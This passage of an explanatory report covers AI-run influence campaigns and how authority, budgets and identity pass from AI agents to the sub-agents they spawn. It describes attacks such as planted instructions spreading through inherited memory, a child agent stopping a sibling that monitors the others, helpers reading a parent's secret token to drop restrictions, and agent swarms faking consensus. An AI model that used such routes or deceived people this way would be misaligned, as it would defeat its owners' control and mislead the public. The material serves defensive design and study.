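It is much less clear whether the large number of comments influenced anyone. In Li's data, 93.8 percent of comments replied to a post and not to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second agent reciprocated about 1 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 percent in typical human networks. Li also cites an analysis that put the Gini coefficient for upvotes at 0.979, so attention was even more concentrated than posting.

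### Campaigns aimed at people

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one from Iran and one from Russia. Both campaigns used a small number of false identities, and people did much of the work.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and presented them as Americans or other Westerners covering foreign affairs. They had ChatGPT polish articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and draft emails pitching the articles to editors. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI found nearly 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or syndicated between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian. These received limited attention, according to Fakti.bg's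 *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda*.

The comparison is useful because one operator tried both methods. An editor's decision to run an article gave it a ready audience, which the comments lacked. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern more widely, with efforts to place stories in established media appearing to reach more people than efforts that relied on fake social accounts. Still, the count of 100 articles doesn't measure how many people read them, and the outlets were small or medium-sized.

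The Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center. They recruited people in Latin America, who apparently did not know who they were working for, to interview experts and write reports. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to help write memos to their superiors. In one memo, they said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet did report one such event. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament proposed an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

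OpenAI rated this campaign five out of six for impact, its highest rating to that point since it began publishing such reports. But much of the evidence comes from the operators' own boasts. OpenAI could not corroborate all of them, and CNA reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts either campaign used, so nobody can use these cases to determine how reach changes with the number of accounts.

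Other campaigns from 2026 spread less widely. In August, OpenAI described a Russia-linked website that presented itself as a think tank, published copied academic work and ranked countries on a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. Most of its posts drew few views, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, and OpenAI put it at the low end of level three on the same six-level scale. In June, OpenAI reported on a network of Chinese origin that campaigned against building data centres in the United States, and found no evidence of meaningful spread beyond the network's own activity. In another Russia-linked case, which UNITED24 Media reported, one prompt produced seven draft posts and six X accounts published one each, which made one author look like six people with very little work.

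All of these operators used AI mainly as a writing tool. In a New York Times article, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) describe something closer to one actor running many agents. US officials and security researchers told them that Iran, China and groups in Israel had deployed hundreds of agents on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok. The agents opened fake accounts by themselves, filled them with false posts about politics and coordinated their messages. The reporters call the campaigns crude.

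The operators in the Times cases used open Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, and in most cases they had turned off the safeguards. OpenAI is best placed to catch people who use ChatGPT, so its reports may well under-represent operators who run large numbers of agents on their own computers.

### The argument about malicious swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argue that many agents could be effective where sending more messages is not. Their main worry is false consensus. In their account, agents map a social network and join its communities under lasting identities. They then introduce the same claim in communities that otherwise have little in common, and they like one another's posts. Real members see what looks like broad agreement among unconnected people. People tend to adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and some will repeat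 the claim themselves. Meanwhile, the agents can test many versions of a message and spread whichever gets the best response.

In *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*, Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst write that a swarm acts "less like a megaphone and more like a coordinated social organism." The number of agents matters here because fifty accounts can fake a crowd if readers take them for fifty people, which a single account cannot do.

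Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check where messages come from, and they think a move to smaller communities or verified news outlets could reduce them. Their evidence that AI can persuade comes largely from laboratory experiments in which conversations with language models shifted deep-seated beliefs, but the models didn't have to attract an audience first.

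Two of the other harms that Schroeder and colleagues describe don't require persuading the public. One is harassment, in which thousands of personas wear down a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life. The other is the contamination of AI training data. Their example is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that few humans visit. They infer that it is meant for the software that collects text for training language models. If so, the network can work without human readers, and the number of copies may matter a good deal. The copying is documented, but its effect on later models is mostly a forecast.

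They also think agents could put pressure on other agents. Citing 2025 work by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, they write that a society of agents may pass a tipping point, on its own or because an adversary pushed it, and abandon the constraints its designers built in. A hostile minority would then be a danger to a group of agents that makes decisions together, even with no human audience.

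### Are reach and trust the bottleneck?

*Don't Panic Yet*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues against expecting AI content to swing elections. It disputes the assumption, common in such warnings, that more or better propaganda will change more minds, though it was not written as a reply to the swarms paper. The essay argues that audiences already have far more material than they can look at, choose most of what they see, and discount sources they don't trust.

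The essay's best evidence comes from field experiments on political campaigning. An analysis of 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections estimated that the average effect on candidate choice was zero, and nine more experiments by the same researchers also averaged zero. One study that comes close to testing volume directly showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and found only small effects on turnout. Repetition makes claims more believable in the laboratory, but the essay cites work in which this effect disappears when people distrust the source. Repeating Donald Trump's false statements increased belief in them among Republicans and reduced it among Democrats.

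That is a strong argument against volume alone, but it is less decisive against Schroeder and colleagues, because a political ad openly comes from a campaign, while a swarm's accounts pose as ordinary people. The 754 ads don't show whether people would respond differently to messages from apparent peers. The essay's evidence about elections also stops at 2024, before agents could open and run networks of accounts by themselves. It is still disputed whether false personas can earn trust and an audience as easily as they can produce text. The Iranian comments are some evidence that they can't, or at least that these personas didn't. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns but likewise regards their influence on public opinion as an open question.

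The Russian campaign Storm-1516 shows how much reach an operator can get by using someone else's audience. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University measured that reach by tracking 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, most of them about luxury purchases (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). One story alleged that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could compare the number of posts on X containing both words in the weeks before and after the story appeared. On average, a story accounted for about 8 percent of all discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the week after its release.

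The operators reached 8 percent mainly through influencers who already had followers, not through many new accounts. The figure measures discussion of the story, not belief in it, and a keyword count would also include posts mocking or debunking it. Linvill thinks the discussion itself may be the goal. A politician who sees everyone discussing a scandal may conclude that voters believe it, and act accordingly, even if few of them do.

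## What authority does a spawned agent inherit?

The shop owner gave permission to one purchasing agent. When that agent starts fifty helpers, software has to determine what each helper may do, and the owner may never see the decision. Agents already start helpers in ordinary office work. In *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, Claude Fable 5 started subagents in 89 percent of its runs and averaged 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and one of Alibaba's Qwen models did so in 12 to 13 percent. According to the paper, better performance doesn't explain the heavy use, so the number of subagents seems to depend a good deal on which model the user picks.

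### Three ways to equip a child

In the simplest design, every child uses the parent's credentials. The helpers log in to suppliers' sites with the purchasing agent's key, so each can do whatever the purchasing agent can. The owner can't withdraw one helper's access without cutting off the other fifty agents. An accidental benefit of sharing a key is that if a supplier limits purchases per key, the limit covers all fifty-one agents together, because the supplier sees a single customer.

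Another design gives each helper its own identity and a full copy of the parent's permissions. The owner can then switch off one helper and leave the rest running. But a helper that only needs to read catalogues can also place orders, and any per-agent limit now allows fifty-one times as much in total.

The third design gives each child a narrower grant that fits its task. Someone has to choose that grant, because attenuation alone doesn't guarantee a narrower one. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) defines attenuation so that an agent may pass on all the authority it holds.

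The choice matters most when an outsider hijacks a helper. The attacker may get the shop's customer records if the helper can open them and send email, but gains very little if the helper can only read catalogues.

### Narrowing authority at each step

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes an agent's scope with four lists: the resources it may use, the kinds of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle and the combinations of actions it may not perform. When a parent starts a child, software outside the model compares the parent's permissions with those defined for the child's role and keeps only what appears in both:

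child's scope = parent's scope ∩ scope of the child's role

Suppose the purchasing agent may read catalogues, request quotes and place orders. It starts a helper in the role of "quote collector", which covers reading catalogues, requesting quotes and reading the shop's sales records. The helper can read catalogues and request quotes. It can't place orders, because its role doesn't include them, and it can't read the sales records, because its parent never had access to them. If the helper starts a child of its own, that child can't have any permissions the helper lacks.

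A spawned agent inherits its parent's bans on combining certain permissions, and it can add bans but not lift them. These bans are needed because an agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. When a session has many agents, the software has to check the bans against the whole session's history, because otherwise one agent could read a document and another could send it.

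Muruaga tested the design by inserting the attacker's action directly into an agent's run, so the result didn't depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that face hidden instructions, the share of attempted data leaks that succeeded fell from between 75 and 100 percent to zero in all four areas tested. The restrictions also reduced the agents' usefulness on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

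Muruaga also warns against mistaking a record of delegation for a limit on it. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one service act on a user's behalf, has an extension that can list who acted for whom. That list helps with tracing, but it doesn't reduce anyone's permissions.

### Tokens that a holder can only restrict

In Muruaga's design, central software computes each narrower grant. A token called a macaroon lets the parent agent narrow the grant itself. In *Macaroons* (2014), Birgisson, Politz and colleagues proposed these tokens as a replacement for cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in to a website. Cookies are easy to steal and carry broad authority. A macaroon carries a list of caveats, conditions that must all hold before the site accepts the token.

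The security comes from a chain of codes. HMAC is a standard function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code, which nobody can feasibly compute without the key. Suppose a supplier's site holds a secret key k and issues a token to the purchasing agent:

s₀ = HMAC(k, "customer 4417")

The agent receives the text "customer 4417" and the code s₀. Before it hands the token to a helper, it adds a caveat and uses the old code as the key for a new one:

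s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "catalogue only")

The helper receives both pieces of text and s₁, but not s₀. It can add a further caveat in the same way, for instance before it starts a child of its own:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "until 18:00")

When someone presents the token, the site starts from k, recomputes the three codes and accepts the token if the last one matches and both conditions hold. A helper that tried to delete "catalogue only" would need s₀ to compute a valid code without it, and nobody can derive s₀ from s₁.

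This suits an agent that starts many children quickly, because it can prepare fifty restricted tokens without contacting the supplier. In their abstract, Birgisson and colleagues describe macaroons as about as efficient and easy to deploy as cookies. But the restriction works only if the parent keeps the original token private. A helper that can read its parent's files or memory may find s₀ there, which would let it bypass the caveat.

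### A subset is not a budget

A macaroon is also a string of text, so a parent agent can easily give copies to fifty children. That is harmless if the caveat is "catalogue only", but not if it is "orders up to $1,000". The fifty children could then spend $50,000 in total, on top of whatever the parent spends, even though each child's grant obeys attenuation.

This is because attenuation is a rule about subsets. If B is the parent's limit and bᵢ is the limit of child i, it requires

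bᵢ ≤ B for each child i

and places no condition on the sum. To protect the owner's money, the system needs a budget rule:

b₁ + b₂ + … + b₅₀ + what the parent keeps ≤ B

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that two child agents can hold the same narrow permission, but only one can be entitled to use the last unit of a shared budget. Some agent tokens carry a dollar ceiling that shrinks along the delegation chain. Zhu and Wang note that in one such design the ceiling applies to each token separately, so other software still has to add up the spending across tokens.

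| How the $1,000 limit reaches fifty children | Limit per child | Most the children can spend together |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Narrowed to a tenth | $100 | $5,000 |
| Lent in equal parts | $20 | $1,000 |
| Drawn from one shared balance | whatever is left | $1,000 |

Every row obeys the subset rule. Even when each child's limit is narrowed to a tenth, the group can still spend five times what the owner allowed, and inspecting a single child's token would not reveal this.

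When each child gets a copy of its parent's limit, the total that agents can spend grows with each generation. If every child starts fifty children and copies its limit again, the 2,500 grandchildren can spend $2.5 million. Lending keeps total spending within the original budget at any depth. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves this by working up from the bottom of the tree. An agent without children stays within its own budget. If a parent's budget covers its own costs plus the budgets of all its children, and every child's branch stays within that child's budget, then the parent's branch stays within the parent's budget. Repeating this step up to the root shows that the whole tree stays within the root's budget.

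The same reasoning applies to rate limits. A supplier might let the purchasing agent make 60 requests a minute. Fifty children, each with its own copy of that limit, can make 3,000, which could overwhelm a small supplier's site. A shared queue is the better way to keep the total at 60, because lending each child 1.2 requests a minute would be clumsy.

It also applies to the right to start agents. Suppose each agent may start fifty children and the tree may be at most three levels deep below the parent. The total is then

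50 + 50² + 50³ = 127,550

A limit on depth therefore does little to limit the number of agents. An agent can also lend a child part of its allowance of descendants. If an agent with an allowance of fifty starts one child and lends it ten, it has 50 − 1 − 10 = 39 left.

A design that tracks spending can still miss the combined total across sibling agents. Muruaga sets ceilings for depth, computing cost and irreversible actions, among other things, and counts a parent's past consumption against each child's limits. This supports a proof that no child can do more damage than its parent could. But the proof covers only a single line of descent and doesn't add up what siblings do. Suppose the same accounting applied to the owner's money, with a $1,000 limit, and the parent had spent $400 before creating fifty children. Each child would have $600 left, so with separate counters they could spend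 $30,000 between them. A single counter for the whole session would prevent this.

### Keeping the total correct

Giving each spawned agent a fixed share of the parent's budget is easy to enforce but wasteful. If fifty agents get $20 each, one that finds a bargain at $300 has to ask the parent for more, while the other forty-nine may spend nothing. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) suggests that the parent keep 10 to 15 percent of the budget in reserve and that agents return what they haven't used when they finish.

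*AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, sets aside each child agent's spending limit from its parent's remaining budget and also charges the child's purchases to the parent. It limits the hierarchy to five levels and requires the human principal to sign for each new child. Signing for fifty agents would be tedious, but it makes the principal aware of how many there are.

A shared balance wastes less, but it has to stay accurate when many agents use it at once. Suppose $1,000 remains. Two helpers check the balance, both find enough for an $800 order, and each places an order before either subtracts the cost. Khan (2026) reproduced this kind of error in *Token Budgets* with agents that shared an allowance for model use. With an unprotected counter, the agents exceeded the allowance in all 30 runs. They never exceeded it with three more careful versions, one of which locked the counter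 so that only one agent at a time could check and subtract.

Khan also found the problem in practice. Khan searched public bug reports from 21 agent software projects and found 110 entries about budget failures, 63 of them confirmed overruns. Khan classified 11 of the 110 under delegation among several agents, but that count is rough because two people sorting the entries by cause agreed only moderately. The catalogue can't show how common budget problems are, because Khan searched specifically for them.

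Khan's own remedy makes the mistake hard to write. In the programming language Rust, a programmer can define a budget so that splitting it uses up the original, and a program that later tries to spend the original won't compile. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, splits budgets in a similar way while the program runs. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with $1,000 could lend a child minus $500 and be left with $1,500. The two budgets would still add up to $1,000, so checking the total isn't enough. The next version rejected negative amounts.

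A budget that covers the cost of running the agents is harder to enforce, because the cost of a call to a language model is known only when the call ends. Ye and Tan's system therefore stops an agent after it has exceeded its limit. They report that in a test of 50 research tasks, the budgets given to child agents never added up to more than the parent's. Yet one agent used 56,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) against a limit of 40,000 before the system stopped it.

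Before each call, Khan's system reserves an upper estimate of the call's cost, and it refuses the call if too little of the budget remains. This avoids the overshoot if the estimate is high enough, but the default setting reserves four to six times the actual cost. Either method would have helped in an incident Ye and Tan describe, where two agents sent each other clarification requests for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill.

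### What Amazon's L3M proves

The most ambitious attempt to guarantee both rules comes from a team at Amazon. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's software for running agents, which is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about a program. The software won't build if someone changes it so that a proof no longer holds.

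A human writes the first grant, which specifies, for example, which folders an agent may change, which websites it may contact and whether it may start other agents. To start a child, an agent submits a proposed grant for the child. L3M checks this against the parent's grant, which is stored in a ledger that ordinary agents can't edit. If the proposed grant exceeds the parent's, L3M refuses the request rather than trimming it. If the request is approved, the child gets tokens only for what its grant covers, and its model is given no tools that need other tokens. Hidden instructions in a web page therefore can't widen the grant, even if they change the model's requests.

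In L3M, Eisenach and colleagues prove that no child starts with a grant that exceeds its parent's, that no agent can issue a grant to itself, and that every descendant stays within the root agent's grant plus each ancestor's own work and mail. The last bound includes work and mail because each agent keeps them under its own name and its children may receive access to them, but the root's grant doesn't list them. Without that addition, the bound would already fail for the first child.

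The proof doesn't cover two cases. First, L3M checks a later change to a grant against the authority of whoever issues the change, so a grandparent can give a grandchild something that the parent between them doesn't have. Second, a human can issue any new grant at any time. This exception seems unavoidable, since the authority comes from humans, but it lets a careless owner undo the guarantee.

For budgets, L3M uses "fuel", counted in calls to a language model. In the paper's phrase, fuel is "lent, not minted". The theorem covers a parent that lends to several children in one go:

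sum of the children's limits + what the parent has left ≤ the parent's original limit

If a parent with 1,000 calls lends 15 to each of fifty children, the children hold 750 and the parent has 250 left. L3M refuses a loan larger than the parent's remaining fuel and returns the loan when a child retires. The proof covers one such round of loans, but Eisenach and colleagues haven't proved that the total stays correct over a whole run with many loans and returns. Such a proof would be worthwhile because accounting tends to go wrong when budgets are returned, as the case of the lost reply below illustrates.

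Fuel limits how many model calls the agents make, but not how many saucepans they buy. A thousand calls could still be enough to run several hundred agents that each cast one vote in the marketplace's supplier ratings. If the owner sets no fuel limit, the only limit on the session is the model provider's bill.

The theorems concern individual checks. The claim that the checks together secure the whole system rests on argument and testing, and it does not cover agents that a human has given unrestricted access to the computer. A hijacked agent can still do harm within the authority it was granted.

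Tight grants of authority also limit what agents can accomplish. Eisenach and colleagues gave agents 37 computing tasks, with three attempts at each. L3M's agents solved 41.7 percent of the tasks when they had access to a general command line. Restricting them to tools whose effects L3M could undo or confine in advance lowered that to 27.0 percent. Claude Code, running the same model with its permission checks off, solved 59.5 percent, though part of its lead probably reflects how little tuning L3M has had.

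### What OpenClaw's children inherited

Popular agent software has been far less strict. In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) examined OpenClaw, the program behind most agents on Moltbook. They assumed an attacker had already taken over one agent and asked whether the damage could spread to others.

In one model, a group of agents forms a tree with a main agent at the root, and every other agent has exactly one parent. Each agent has a role, a set of capabilities such as starting or stopping other agents, and a memory. A child may inherit all, part or none of its parent's memory. The child may exist for one task or persist, and it may hold a continuing conversation or carry out a job and report back.

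A secure system should then preserve three invariants, which are conditions that hold at all times:

- An agent may stop only its own children, except that the main agent may stop any agent.
- A child's memory contains no more than its inheritance setting allows.
- A child's access to tools stays within what its role needs.

OpenClaw broke all three, and Cai and colleagues group the failures into four classes.

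One class is unrestricted inheritance of memory. A child agent with its own conversation received its parent's full context, even if its job was unrelated. In one demonstration, a child asked to tell jokes about history followed a rule that the user had given only to the main agent. An instruction that an attacker plants in the main agent's memory can therefore reach every such descendant without further effort.

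OpenClaw also lacked role-based limits on tools. Whatever their job, child agents received almost all of the parent's tools, including the ability to run commands on the computer. The two failures make each other worse, because a child agent inherits both the instruction and the tools to carry it out.

Another failure can occur after a child starts, because the child works from a snapshot. If the owner then corrects an order or the parent deletes a malicious instruction, the child may never receive the change and may keep following the old version.

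Finally, one child agent could stop a sibling if someone told it to in ordinary language. An attacker could use this to stop an agent assigned to monitor the others.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the failures with models from five other companies, so switching models does not fix them. They also examined two other programs, Hermes and Agent Zero. Neither offers child agents with continuing conversations, which rules out the sibling attack, and both pass on less memory. But neither enforces a link between a child's role and its tools. Cai and colleagues attribute the better results mainly to missing features rather than deliberate protection, and expect new features could bring the problems back.

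The main proposed defence is a central registry that records each child agent's permitted tools and capabilities when the child starts. The registry then checks every action, and a parent can't register anything it doesn't hold itself. Only a child's parent gets permission to stop it. The proposal for memory is to sort it into labelled segments and pass on only those that the child's role requires. A shared log would mark information that has since been changed or withdrawn, and children would check the log before acting.

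These look like the right places to intervene, though the experiments test only the failures, not the defences. The memory filter depends on accurate labels, which Cai and colleagues leave to future work. The registry fixes a child's permissions for its lifetime, so nobody can get the system to widen them, but an owner who wants to reduce a running child's authority has to stop it and start another.

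All three invariants are subset rules, so fifty helpers could each stay within their role, hold only the memory they need and leave their siblings alone, and still spend $50,000. The registry would need a running balance to prevent that. L3M's grants and fuel wouldn't by themselves keep a malicious instruction out of the text a parent passes on. A secure design has to restrict inherited memory as well as permissions, because memory influences what an agent tries to do with the permissions it has.

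### Children that outlive their parent

The purchasing agent may finish, crash or lose its connection while some of its helpers are still working. A helper that keeps running without its parent is called an orphan. It still holds valid credentials, but no agent is left to correct it or collect its results.

Expiry times are the simplest protection. A macaroon's time limit works like any other caveat, so a child can shorten the limit it receives but can't extend it. If the owner's token expires at 18:00, every token that descends from it expires by then too. But if a parent crashes at 10:00, its orphaned children can still use their tokens for up to eight hours.

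L3M ties a child agent's lifetime more closely to its parent's. When someone retires an agent, L3M retires all its descendants, starting with the deepest, and deletes their grants, so nothing can run under their names again. The right to start agents has three levels: none, temporary children only, or children that persist. A temporary child ends as soon as the call that started it returns. That would suit the shop's helpers, which only have to bring back a quote.

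Lent budgets can fail because stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already started. Zhu and Wang give an example that also applies to the shop. The owner allows two orders, and the purchasing agent assigns one to helper A and one to helper B. B places its order. A sends its order too, but the supplier's reply gets lost. The purchasing agent eventually assumes that A has failed, takes back its unused order and gives it to B, which places a second order. Then A's original order goes through. The shop has made three purchases on a budget for two, although every step looked reasonable.

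Under the proposed solution, the system never returns money to the available budget merely because time has passed. Once an order may have been sent, its cost stays reserved until the supplier confirms the purchase or there is reliable proof that it didn't happen and no longer can. If the outcome is never established, the system writes the amount off. The amounts that are available, in transit, reserved, uncertain, spent and written off must always add up to what the owner issued. The owner may lose the use of some of the budget but can't overspend.

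Zhu and Wang also show that if two groups of helpers lose contact with each other, no protocol can make the last unassigned $20 available to both, because neither group can tell whether the other has spent it. The owner must either divide the money beforehand, so that both groups can keep working with fixed amounts, or share it and accept that some helpers will have to wait. Zhu and Wang's software stayed within its budget in tests with deliberate crashes, repeated messages and lost connections. The budget guarantee assumes that every purchase passes through a gateway that checks it, so it doesn't cover a helper that has another way to pay.

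If the owner cancels the purchasing agent's permission, the helpers' permissions should end too. With macaroons, a site can do this in one step by cancelling the root key, since all derived tokens depend on it. Cancelling only one helper's branch takes more work, because the site may not know which tokens the purchasing agent has derived. A July 2026 internet draft by Sweeney proposes revoking permissions down the whole chain in real time. It also gives agents only tokens for particular operations and keeps the underlying credentials from them, so an orphaned agent can't use those credentials to keep acting.

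### Checking a chain from another organisation

All of this is easiest when one organisation runs every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish that case from shared environments with agreed rules and from the open internet, where no central authority exists. With each step, the organisation that deploys the agents has less power over the available controls. People rarely delegate a task through several organisations in a row, but agents routinely do, according to *AuthZ Sharing for Agents* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body.

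A supplier may receive an order from one of the shop's helpers, which presents a chain of grants from the owner to the purchasing agent to itself. The supplier needs to know that each grant is genuine and that none exceeds the one before it. Macaroons don't solve this directly, because checking one requires the secret key behind it. A supplier can therefore check tokens that it issued itself but not tokens that the shop's system issued. Anyone can check a digital signature with a public key, so signatures avoid that problem, but they leave others.

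Reece's draft, last revised in August 2026, sets out requirements for a solution but does not describe a mechanism. It is one person's proposal, submitted to WIMSE, the IETF working group on the identity of software that operates across several systems. Its central requirement is that the supplier can confirm, from the credentials it receives, that no step in the chain widened the authority. Reece finds no widely deployed system that allows this between organisations while also supporting withdrawal of authority and joint records. Others have begun to propose parts of such a system. For example, *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Zhu, Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) defines a verifiable list of delegations inside the token, intended to prevent agents from gaining privileges along the way.

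Reece doesn't want the supplier to contact the shop's systems for every request, because this is slow, fails when those systems are down and reveals to the shop's organisation exactly where and when its agents act. But a supplier that checks offline may not know that the owner has withdrawn permission. If it updates its list of cancelled permissions every hour, a helper that loses its authority at 10:05 may be able to order until 11:00, which is a long time for a machine. Reece asks for a maximum age for the list, beyond which the supplier has to refuse requests. A shorter maximum reduces this delay but makes the supplier depend more on the network.

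A signature also proves only that the holder of a certain key approved something. When a supplier first deals with the shop, the supplier has to establish that the key belongs to the shop. Reece thinks some uncertainty at that first contact can't be removed, but later transactions can build on the first.

The draft also assumes that the agent can get access only through the delegation chain. Reece points out that if the agent also holds the owner's password or an open login session, a valid chain shows what the owner delegated but not that the agent acted under that delegation. The agent may have placed the order as the owner. An organisation that lets child agents share their parent's credentials therefore gains little from adding a chain that narrows their authority.

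Reece's ten requirements don't include a running total. They do require that evidence of a human's approval for a particular action count only once, so a helper can't use the same approval for two orders. Otherwise, each step must only pass on a subset of the authority it received. The shop's fifty helpers could each show a different supplier a valid token for $1,000, and each supplier would correctly accept it, because none can see the other forty-nine orders. An honest owner can prevent this by limiting each helper to $20 or by paying for every order from one account that holds $1,000, but a supplier can't insist on either from the token alone.

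## How is an action traced through a chain of agents to a principal?

Suppose one of a shop's fifty AI agents accepts a supplier's terms, commits the shop to buying 400 saucepans and stops running. The owner then denies agreeing to the purchase. To hold the shop to the deal, the supplier has to connect the agent to the account that started it, and that account to a person or company. These two connections rely on different systems.

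### From an account to a person

Identity binding means checking an identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, and many services already do the checking. Banks have to check who their customers are, and any site with a login can attribute an agent's actions to the account it used, though the account may lead only to a pseudonym. According to Chan and colleagues, there is no comparable system for agents that deal directly with one another, or for other parties who accept some responsibility for an agent, such as insurers. A chain can also end in several identities. If an employee's agent places an order, the employee, the manager who reviewed it and the company may all bear some responsibility.

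An action can carry metadata or a watermark that links it to the principal. For instance, an agent's internet phone calls could carry a tag identifying the person who controls it, which would help against scams. But someone can strip out metadata and perhaps remove a watermark, and a tag that everyone can read reveals the owner's identity to every supplier.

A trusted intermediary could instead hold the identity and disclose it only when someone has good reason to ask. Internet providers do something similar when they give investigators customer information in a criminal case. Chan and colleagues leave open who may ask and under what conditions. An intermediary that responds only to the police would not help the supplier with the saucepans in a commercial dispute.

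Another open question is how finely to link actions to identities. Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone could link every mouse click to an identity, and suggest that groups of actions may be a better unit. For a shop, a whole order seems to be about the right unit.

They expect online platforms to drive adoption of identity binding, partly because fake accounts cost platforms money. In one case they cite, someone defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming synthetically generated music through multiple fake accounts. Identity binding would have made this harder, since Spotify could have seen that the accounts had one owner.

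### Agent IDs

A supplier can know who the owner is without knowing which of the owner's agents acted. Chan and colleagues propose *agent IDs* to distinguish the agents. An agent ID is at minimum a unique identifier for one instance of an agent, with cryptographic protection against forgery. Helper 17 and helper 18 would have different IDs even though they run on the same model for the same owner. The ID can also carry a description of the system, certificates about its behaviour and a link to the owner's identity.

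An ID could also connect a helper to the agent that started it. Chan and colleagues consider an agent that splits a harmful task among several sub-agents, which leaves investigators to reconstruct the whole task. An ordinary OAuth token works with a single service, so it can't link an agent's actions at different suppliers. IP addresses are also unreliable for this, because they change and several users may share one.

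A service that deals only with agents can refuse any that lack an ID. The supplier's website also serves people and ordinary programs, which have no such IDs, so an agent that omits its ID may be mistaken for either. Chan and colleagues suggest tests like the puzzles that websites use to screen out bots, but only as a stopgap, because the tests work only while agents behave differently from people and other software.

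Attackers can steal IDs, and a leaked log of an agent's activity would show them which agents are worth targeting and which websites those agents visit. Certificates attached to an ID can also mislead. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. They cite evidence that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

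### When the log shows only the user

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the OAuth extension that can list who acted for whom. It describes two ways an agent can present itself to a service: impersonation and delegation.

In *impersonation*, the agent uses a token that names only the owner. As far as the supplier can tell, the owner placed the order. In *delegation*, the token names both the owner and the agent and shows that the agent is acting for the owner.

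Attenuation alone doesn't make a helper's actions traceable. A helper can use an impersonation token that is valid only for one purpose, for a minute or for a single use, and still leave no trace of itself.

Without a trace, an owner can blame an agent for an order they placed by hand and now regret, but can't prove it when an agent really did go wrong. Yet many organisations run their agents on shared keys. Fisher (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that credential sharing and static tokens will revive weaknesses that security specialists have spent decades trying to eliminate (quoted in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*).

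### A token for an owner, an agent and a helper

Under RFC 8693, the token that helper 17 shows the supplier might contain the following:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.shop.example",
  "aud":   "https://orders.supplier.example",
  "scope": "quotes",
  "sub":   "owner@shop.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "helper-17",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The "iss" field names the issuer (the shop's login server), and "aud" names the service that should accept the token. "Scope" lists what the token permits. The outer "sub" (subject) is the owner. The "act" field names the current actor, helper 17, and a second "act" nested inside it names the purchasing agent, which acted earlier. In a longer chain, the earliest agent would be the most deeply nested. A real token would normally also have an expiry time and the issuer's signature.

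This token would help in the dispute over the saucepans. It links the helper to the owner and shows that the helper had permission only to request quotes.

The shop's software builds the token in steps. The purchasing agent starts with a token that names the owner as subject and the agent as actor. When the agent starts helper 17, the helper asks the login server to exchange that token for a new one. The helper sends the purchasing agent's token, which represents the owner, and a token that proves its own identity. The server checks both, and may also check whether the old token lists the helper as allowed to act for the owner. It then issues a new token with the helper as the current actor and the purchasing agent nested inside.

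But the token that proves the helper's identity is optional. Without it, the server can issue only an impersonation token, and the supplier won't learn that a helper was involved. Even when the helper sends both tokens, the server need not record the helper as the actor. An organisation can therefore follow the standard and still have logs that show only its users.

### What a service may do with earlier agents

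Jones and colleagues require the supplier to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to accept the token. The record of earlier agents in the chain is "informational only".

Suppose the supplier has banned the purchasing agent after a string of cancelled orders, and helper 17 then presents the token above. A supplier that follows the standard can't refuse helper 17 just because the purchasing agent appears in the token's history. The supplier can ban helper 17, but the purchasing agent can start another helper with a new name. A ban on the owner lasts because the owner's name stays in the subject field however many agents the chain contains.

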